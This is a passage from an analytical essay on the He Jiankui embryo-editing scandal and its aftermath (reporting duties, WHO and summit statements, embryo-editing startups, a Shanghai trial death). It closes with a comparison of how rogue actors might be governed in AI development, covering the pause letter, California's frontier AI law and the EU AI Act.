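Henry Greely, a law professor at Stanford, wanted scientists to punish conduct like He Jiankui's severely enough to deter imitators, and to accept a duty to disclose it. Greely (2019) explained that scientists keep quiet because people learn from childhood not to be a "snitch", peer review depends on confidentiality, and informing on a colleague will almost certainly ruin the relationship. Greely also saw some value in confidentiality, because it lets researchers talk freely without fear that a rival will publish first. A workable duty would therefore have to be narrow, covering attempted pregnancies but not every doubtful idea a colleague mentions.

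A duty to disclose also requires someone to receive the report. In *International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed*, Schaefer, Labude and colleagues (2020) pointed to the number of people who had known about He and proposed an international channel for reporting such experiments. This would have given Matthew Porteus someone to tell, but a national authority would still have had to be willing to act on the report.

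Zhai Xiaomei, a Chinese bioethicist who had sat on the Hong Kong organising committee, and colleagues argued that self-regulation by scientists is necessary but not sufficient. The case supports both parts of this claim. Only scientists were close enough to He to learn of the plan early, and some did. But none of them could inspect his hospital, seize his records or stop an embryo transfer. The Chinese state could have done all three if anyone had alerted it.

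### The commission, the WHO and the London summit

The US academies and Britain's Royal Society convened an international commission in response to the Hong Kong organisers' request for a pathway from research to clinical use. The commission concluded in September 2020 that nobody should attempt a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers could reliably make precise changes without unwanted ones, which no one could yet do. It recommended limiting the first uses to serious diseases caused by a single gene, in couples with little or no chance of having a healthy child without editing. The edit would have to produce a version of the gene that is already common in the population.

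He's experiment would have failed on each of these points, most clearly because HIV infection is not a genetic disease. A researcher would therefore find it far harder to falsely claim to meet the commission's standards than the 2017 criteria. But the standards are only advice unless a country writes them into law. The commission also asked for an international panel to assess the science and a body to receive reports of rule-breaking.

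The World Health Organization (WHO) formed an expert committee in December 2018. The committee opened a registry for genome-editing trials, initially as a pilot in 2019, and published a governance framework and recommendations in July 2021. These covered both somatic and heritable editing, and included a confidential way to report illegal or unsafe research. The WHO cannot compel governments to adopt any of this. The registry is also weak because researchers can register trials late, as He did after the twins were born. After new embryo research appeared in June 2026, committee member Jamie Metzl wrote that "far too little has happened" since the recommendations.

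In March 2023 the organisers of the third international summit, in London, declared that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time". Their conditions for any future use included legal authorisation and rigorous oversight as well as safety. Much of their closing statement was about the cost of somatic treatments for diseases such as sickle cell. This statement is not binding either, but its tone was less favourable to heritable editing than that of the Hong Kong statement.

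### Has anyone done it again?

Dattaro (2026), in *Experts call human-embryo-editing study a ‘gateway’ to ethically questionable uses*, counts only the three children born from embryos He edited, and no later birth has come to light. One could have stayed secret, since the public did not hear of He's twins until they were several weeks old. A better sign that no one has followed He is the case of Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist and the one scientist who openly wanted to. In 2019 Rebrikov announced that he hoped to implant edited embryos, first to prevent HIV infection and later to prevent inherited deafness. Russia's health ministry called such work premature, and Rebrikov is not known to have gone ahead.

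He Jiankui left prison in April 2022. That November he announced a laboratory in Beijing to develop gene therapies for rare diseases, starting with Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Hong Kong approved a visa for him in February 2023 and cancelled it after officials suspected false statements in his application. In September a private college in Wuhan made him director of a new institute of genetic medicine. By then he had proposed new research on embryos, including an edit meant to protect against Alzheimer's disease, but said it would not lead to a pregnancy.

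He lost his university post and went to prison because of his conviction, but his career did not end, and he did not stay contrite. In 2025 his X account carried jokes about gene editing and his time in prison. Cathy Tie, a Canadian biotech entrepreneur and then his partner, ran the account for a while, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*. Tie said that China would not let him leave the country. The couple separated in July 2025.

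His punishment seems to have made other scientists cautious about what they say in public. In a 2026 article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, a Boston journalist reported hearing from scientists who "secretly think" the field should relax about editing embryos. Most were too timid to say so openly, and the journalist supposed they had He's fate in mind. This kind of deterrence keeps people quiet without changing their minds, so it may not last if the law changes or a respected laboratory goes first.

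### The companies

In the United States, the main barrier is a clause that Congress has attached to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) budget since 2015. It bars the FDA from considering any application to start a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo, and no trial can lawfully begin without the FDA's permission. The clause applies to companies as well as universities, but only as long as Congress keeps renewing it. Some observers told NPR (2025) that the Trump administration's dislike of regulation and support for fertility treatment could bring a change.

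In August 2025 Tie announced a company to edit embryos, the first to say publicly that it intended to create gene-edited babies. She called it Manhattan Project, after the programme that built the atomic bomb, and promised to work "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions". The company soon changed its name to Manhattan Genomics. It stopped work at the end of the year after Tie fell out with her co-founder, Eriona Hysolli, who had trained in George Church's laboratory. In March 2026 Tie launched Origin Genomics in New York.

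Origin Genomics promised in its launch statement to operate only in the United States and under an independent institutional review board (a research ethics committee). This is a modest safeguard, because the board cannot waive the federal restriction, and He Jiankui had also pointed to an ethics committee. Tie's legal strategy is to use state "Right to Try" laws, which give patients access to treatments the FDA has not approved. The Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing, calls this an "end-run" around federal law. The strategy looks doubtful, since these laws are for people who are already ill and a state cannot cancel a federal prohibition. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that the company is testing its methods on cells for now.

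Preventive, a San Francisco company co-founded by the CRISPR scientist Lucas Harrington, has richer backers. Inshorts' *Biotech startup Preventive pushes boundary of embryo gene editing* names Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. MIT Technology Review put its funding at $30 million in 2025. Preventive describes its work as research into whether editing can safely prevent genetic disease, not as reproduction. Undark (2026) lists Preventive, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio as companies that had considered using the technology in pregnancies. None of the three is known to have tried.

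### Better embryos, and a longer pause

On 1 June 2026 Dieter Egli, a cell biologist at Columbia University, and his team reported the most precise embryo editing so far. They used base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting through both strands. Starting at the one-cell stage, they edited embryos donated by fertility patients, targeting PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol, and a pair of genes for the fetal form of haemoglobin. The embryos had no disease mutation to correct, and the researchers chose these genes because they were well studied.

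The results removed one of the strongest technical objections to editing embryos. In 2020 Egli and colleagues had found that ordinary CRISPR could leave embryos with the wrong number of chromosomes, but this time they found no such damage and no large deletions. The embryos survived only when the team delivered the editing tool as a protein, and stopped developing when it was delivered as RNA. But Huxiu's *科学家精确编辑人类胚胎基因，引发“定制婴儿”争议* (2026) reports that nearly 80 per cent of the edited embryos were mosaic. Testing a few cells from such an embryo may not show which edits the other cells carry. Egli's team called clinical use "premature".

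Egli broke no rule. The federal government does not fund this kind of research, so he relied on private money, some of it from companies. He accepts clinical use only in exceptional cases, such as when both partners carry two copies of the same disease mutation and so cannot produce a healthy embryo. That is close to the 2020 commission's standard. His backers have wider ambitions. The Hastings Center notes that Nucleus Genomics, which is supporting the next phase of the research, has run subway ads with the words "have a better baby". Krishanu Saha told Dattaro he found it hard to imagine a scenario in which the Columbia work "is medicine".

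In May 2025 three organisations for cell and gene therapy, two scientific societies and an industry alliance, had already called for a longer halt, an international moratorium of ten years. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, repeated the case that August, citing a lack of medical need, unproven safety and unsettled questions of ethics and governance. Firms that sell somatic treatments also have a commercial reason to distance themselves from embryo editing, since another scandal over babies could damage them. That does not weaken the argument about need, because most couples at risk of passing on a disease can already test their embryos and choose a healthy one. The stem-cell biologist Paul Knoepfler also asked for a temporary moratorium in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* (2026). Like the call of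 2019, these appeals have no legal force.

Tie made the opposite case in an opinion piece on heritable editing, which *Trends in Genetics* published at the end of September 2026. Within two weeks *The Scientist* reported, in an article listed by the Center for Genetics and Society, that the piece had put the subject "under intense scrutiny". The journal had let an entrepreneur with a financial interest argue about the ethics of her own product. *The CRISPR Journal* had done something similar on 26 November 2018, when it published an article by He and his team on the ethics of editing embryos. It later retracted the article because they had not disclosed their clinical work. Tie's plans, by contrast, are public, so readers can take her interest into account.

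### A death in Shanghai

The hardest test of Chinese oversight since He's experiment came in 2025, when a six-year-old girl died after an experimental gene-editing treatment at a hospital affiliated with Shanghai Jiaotong University School of Medicine. She had a rare genetic condition that delayed her cognitive development but did not threaten her life, according to CNA's *Chinese university investigating girl's death in gene-editing trial* (2026). China's ban on implanting edited embryos did not apply because this was somatic editing in a child already born.

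Zilong Qiu, the neuroscientist who led the trial, published a paper in *Nature* that did not mention the 6-year-old girl who died in it. In July 2026, a joint investigation by *Science* and Retraction Watch, a website that tracks withdrawn research, made her death public. CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing* quotes their finding that the hospital had used a provision that exempted the treatment from approval by national regulators. The hospital later paid "a modest fine" to a local health authority, and nobody publicly punished Qiu. *Girl's undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the university announced its own inquiry only after the story broke. By 17 November 2026, Qiu had lost his post following a government investigation.

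He Jiankui had hidden his work from the state, whereas a Chinese authority knew about the girl's death and kept it from the public. Journalists exposed both cases, and dismissal followed each time. The Shanghai trial was not the only failure. An Endpoints News report of August 2026, excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, links three deaths to investigator-initiated trials, hospital-run studies that can test cell and gene therapies without national approval.

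Since He's experiment, China has clearly prohibited one act while leaving much of the decision about other risky experiments to the hospitals that run them. A State Council regulation that took effect in May 2026 requires hospitals to file studies of new biomedical technologies with the national health authorities, but the hospitals' own committees still review their science and ethics.

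## What does the case show about rogue actors in AI?

People who want to slow or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) often look to genetics for a precedent. Some cite heritable editing as a dangerous technology that the world has managed to hold back. Others say He Jiankui's case proves that a professional norm stops only the people who accept it. Both arguments rely on the same few facts, and their relevance to AI depends largely on how closely an AI developer's situation resembles his.

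### What scientists' statements can do

Baltimore, who chaired the Hong Kong summit, and Lovell-Badge, who moderated He's session, drew the comparison with AI in an essay on scientists' statements, written for a volume about AI in science. They concede that the 2015 summit statement "had failed to stop a rogue scientist", but still think it was useful. When the news broke in Hong Kong, the organisers already had a standard to apply, because their predecessors had called clinical use irresponsible. Baltimore and Lovell-Badge also want such statements to change with the science, as the summit statements did in 2018 and 2023. They think the series gave scientists and the public a common point of reference and kept the discussion going.

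They know of no further attempt at heritable editing, but they point out that nobody can monitor the whole world, and they are "reluctant to credit the summit statements for this restraint". They discuss AI only at the end, where they write that it may need stricter governance, but that in the meantime leading scientists should propose principles for developing and using it in research.

The Hong Kong summit supports this modest argument, because the organisers condemned He within three days of the news. But the statements on germline editing addressed scientists, who depend on colleagues for posts, grants and publication. A company that trains AI models depends on investors and customers, so an academy's disapproval harms it much less. The advice suits a chemist who uses a chatbot in the laboratory better than the company that built the chatbot.

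### From Asilomar to the pause letter

AI researchers have already tried the Asilomar model. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit co-founded by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, held an invitation-only meeting at the same conference centre. The meeting produced the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 voluntary commitments on research, ethics and long-term issues. In March 2023 the institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute named the 1975 conference as the precedent for the pause in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

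In *Getting democracy wrong*, published in the Journal of Digital Social Research, Blue and Hogan (2024) accept this lineage and consider it a bad sign. They note that scientists in the 1970s paused first and then met to write rules, whereas the AI principles came six years before the request for a pause. They object that the institute concentrated on speculative dangers to future generations, which drew attention away from present harms such as discrimination and surveillance. They also object that outsiders could read the principles but had no say in the agenda.

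Blue and Hogan's third objection concerns money. Publicly funded scientists led the 1975 meeting, while people and firms with a financial interest in AI organised its successor. Paul Berg himself warned in 2008 that "it will simply be too late" for self-governance once corporate scientists dominate a field. At an anniversary workshop in 2000, many of the original organisers had already agreed that their model no longer fitted a commercial science. The objection is well founded, because in 1976 the NIH could make the Asilomar rules a condition of its research grants, but such conditions don't bind a company that pays for its own research.

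The objection about present harms is weaker, because a society can face both kinds of danger at once. The charge of self-regulation also applies more to the principles than to the letter. The Future of Life Institute wrote that decisions about such systems "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", and it asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop, whereas the scientists in 1975 had hoped to avoid legislation. But under the letter's proposal, AI laboratories and independent experts would still write the safety protocols, which is the part of the Asilomar model that Hurlbut attacks.

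### Has the world really stopped germline editing?

The Future of Life Institute's letter uses genetics as a hopeful precedent. "Society has hit pause on other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects," the institute wrote, and a footnote lists human cloning, human germline modification, gain-of-function research (which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them) and eugenics. The footnote cites no law, date or case, and does not mention He.

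Tegmark developed the point in an interview with The World, *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025). He asked how much money someone could make by cloning people and improving their DNA, and said that scientists and the public had discussed the idea in the 1970s and rejected it. "We've stopped a lot of very profitable tech before," he concluded. Tegmark did not mention He Jiankui, whose prison sentence would have been his best evidence that a state was willing to enforce the limit.

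Tegmark oversimplifies the history. The Asilomar organisers kept human genetic intervention off their agenda in 1975, and many countries banned reproductive cloning only after the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996. Both technologies were also unlikely to be very profitable. Hardly anyone wanted a clone, as Peter Mills observed, and most couples at risk of passing on a disease can already screen their embryos. Governments find it easier to stop a product with few buyers than one, such as AI, that companies already sell around the world.

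In October 2025 the institute organised a shorter statement, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* quotes. Its signatories want a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost every mental task, until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in". The statement does not mention genome editing, but its two conditions closely resemble those of the 2015 summit. The summit organisers dropped their condition about society after three years, and nobody had the authority to object. Unless somebody has the job of deciding whether the public has agreed, the condition of public buy-in for AI could be dropped too.

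Some sixty outsiders knew or suspected what He Jiankui was doing, so he was hardly working off the grid. Yet the sceptical view that no norm could have stopped him, and so none had failed, appeared within weeks of the births. ITIF (2018), an American technology think tank, quoted an observer who could not see how scientists might have done more to deter "a rogue actor, working off the grid".

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the RAND Corporation, counts the births as a failure of governance for that reason. The study compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. In both AI and genetic engineering, researchers themselves often raise the alarm, and both fields attract large investments. But geneticists work with cells and patients, which existing laws control, and they broadly agreed about the main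 risks. Vermeer finds no such agreement about AI.

Vermeer concludes from this that a moratorium on AI research is unlikely to succeed until people agree on the risks. The pause of 1974 held because a small community faced a narrow technical hazard. The pause letter had no such advantages, and the laboratories ignored it, as did many of the people who had signed it. Elon Musk signed in March 2023 and announced his own AI company that July. Fountain (2026), in *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, describes the difficulty as a collective action problem, in which nobody wants to slow down unless everyone does.

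The economist Daron Acemoglu also thinks AI is the harder case. He argued in a July 2026 column for Yicai, a Chinese business outlet, that gene editing has respected institutions whose guidance scientists share, while the new AI safety institutes and European bodies lack the authority to restrain the industry. He is probably right about AI, but too confident about genetics. The academies were just as respected in 2017, and their criteria did not stop He Jiankui.

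### The same checkpoints for an AI developer

None of these writers goes through the points at which someone might have stopped He and asks what could stop an AI developer at the same points, so the parallels below go beyond their claims. Suppose a company publishes a limit, such as a promise not to release a model that fails the company's safety tests, and then decides to break it.

**Internal review.** He Jiankui began with an ethics form from a hospital whose committee chair had once been a director of his company. An AI company's safety team has a similar conflict of interest because it works for the company whose product it judges, though it can still refuse to approve a release. In a debate with Tegmark, The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, former White House AI adviser Dean Ball said he suspected that no leading company would release a model that seemed able to overthrow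 the government. But a company that writes its own standard and runs its own tests can change either, so internal review does little to restrain a company that is unwilling to hold back.

China legally requires internal review of some AI research. Rules from the science ministry and nine other bodies, in force since December 2023, require institutions that do sensitive work in medicine, the life sciences or AI to set up an ethics committee. Outside experts must also review certain projects, including work on highly autonomous systems that make decisions affecting safety or health.

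There is little evidence that these rules were a response to He. An essay published by the Hastings Center links him to a different set of rules from the same year, on life science and medical research involving humans, and describes three gaps in ethical governance that he exploited. *Lessons From the He Jiankui Incident*, by Zhai Xiaomei and colleagues in *Issues in Science and Technology*, had called for closer scrutiny of several technologies after the scandal, including AI in medicine. Chinese ethicists therefore made the connection early, but the article doesn't show that the ministry acted on it. Under the rules, review still begins with a committee inside the institution that wants to do the research, and He Jiankui either got past a committee of that kind or forged its approval.

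Matthew Porteus said he did not know how to inform the authorities about He Jiankui. Some AI employees now have a legally protected way to do this in California, where most of the leading American developers have their headquarters. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees who manage catastrophic risks from being punished by developers for reporting a serious danger to the state's attorney general or to federal authorities. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. The Act does not extend this protection to investors, outside advisers or friends at other firms, who are the kind of people He Jiankui confided in. It also does not require employees to report dangers, whereas Henry Greely wanted scientists to accept a duty to speak up.

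He Jiankui entered his trial in a public registry only after the twins were born. The Californian Act requires earlier disclosure. A large developer must publish its safety framework, and must report on each new model by the time it is released. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models that it uses only internally. The framework's voluntary commitments become legally binding once published, though a company can avoid a breach by first weakening the framework and publishing the change with its reasons. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, little more than twice what the Shenzhen court fined He Jiankui personally, and the Act carries no prison sentence.

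Nobody independent examined He's embryos before the transfer. AI companies sometimes let outsiders evaluate their models, and the Future of Life Institute called in its pause letter for independent experts to audit laboratories' safety protocols. An evaluator who is free to publish can make criticism public, whereas He's advisers kept theirs private. But an evaluator who is there only by invitation cannot stop a release, and a company with something to hide would be less likely to invite one.

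**Regulators.** In the debate with Ball, Tegmark proposed that AI companies should have to satisfy independent experts before releasing a powerful model, as drug companies must satisfy the FDA. The Californian Act requires developers to publish and report, but they don't need permission to release a model. The European Union's AI Act gives officials more power. Under the timetable that lawmakers adopted in 2024, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, fine the companies and restrict sales. The Chinese state had comparable power over He but learned of his work too late to use it. The Commission would face the same problem with a model that a company had trained but not yet released.

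### Where the comparison breaks down

China could write its 2021 prohibition around one identifiable act, implanting an edited embryo, which separates laboratory research from an attempted pregnancy. AI has no obvious equivalent, because a company can train a dangerous system, study it and use it internally without releasing it. Ball told Tegmark that any legal definition of superintelligence would probably also cover useful systems. He added that researchers have to build at least part of such a system to find out whether it is safe, so a ban would give one officially approved group a monopoly on the work. Tegmark replied that the law need only specify which harms a company must rule out. That avoids having to define superintelligence, but somebody must then judge the company's evidence, which is much harder than establishing whether a doctor transferred an embryo.

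Cost makes AI easier to regulate than gene editing, and so does visibility, because a large data centre is harder to hide than a fertility clinic's freezer. Greely told the Financial Times (*Jailed for gene-editing, a notorious scientist is not done yet*, 2026) that "hundreds, if not thousands, of scientists could have conducted this experiment" if they had had the money and the stupidity. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute directed its pause at a "very small pool of actors", and suggested that authorities could recognise the relevant training runs by the amount of computing they use.

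This advantage shrinks as models become cheaper to build. Vermeer suggests controls like those on nuclear technology for AI that needs scarce, traceable hardware, and governance like that of genetic engineering for dangerous AI that many people can make. In the second case, trusted bodies such as the US National Academies would help researchers agree on norms. Shared norms may guide careful developers, but they are an odd remedy here because they already failed to stop He Jiankui, who knew his field's norms and went ahead anyway.

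An AI developer's mistake can also spread much faster. He's edits exist in three children and can pass only to their descendants, whereas an AI model is a file that anyone can copy once its developer has put it online. Publicity ended He's experiment at once, but it could not recall a model that thousands of people had downloaded. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act without waiting for another warning shot. The births in Shenzhen were such a warning, and China had time to change its law before anyone repeated the experiment. A regulator who waits for a similar warning in AI is assuming that the first serious breach will be small enough to learn from.

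The case differs from AI most in who is likely to break the rules. A lone researcher who removes the safeguards from a downloaded model would resemble He, but "rogue" is a poor word for a leading company that breaks the rules. He Jiankui worked in secret against the stated position of his field, while most leading AI companies are openly trying to build superintelligence, as Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told Clearer Thinking. These companies also help set the norms they might break. He Jiankui lost his post and his standing when he was exposed, but a company that releases a powerful model too early may gain customers and force its competitors to follow.

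The defector could also be a government. In September 2026 Beijing dismissed American calls for an AI slowdown as fear-mongering (Wilkins, 2026: *Chinese Government Dismisses Tech Billionaire Calls for an AI Slowdown as "Fear-Mongering"*). He's case offers little guidance here, because he went to prison only after a state decided it did not want his work. In its coverage of the births, the Los Angeles Times (2018) recalled a less comfortable precedent, in which many physicists opposed the hydrogen bomb on principle and some of them ended up helping their government build it.
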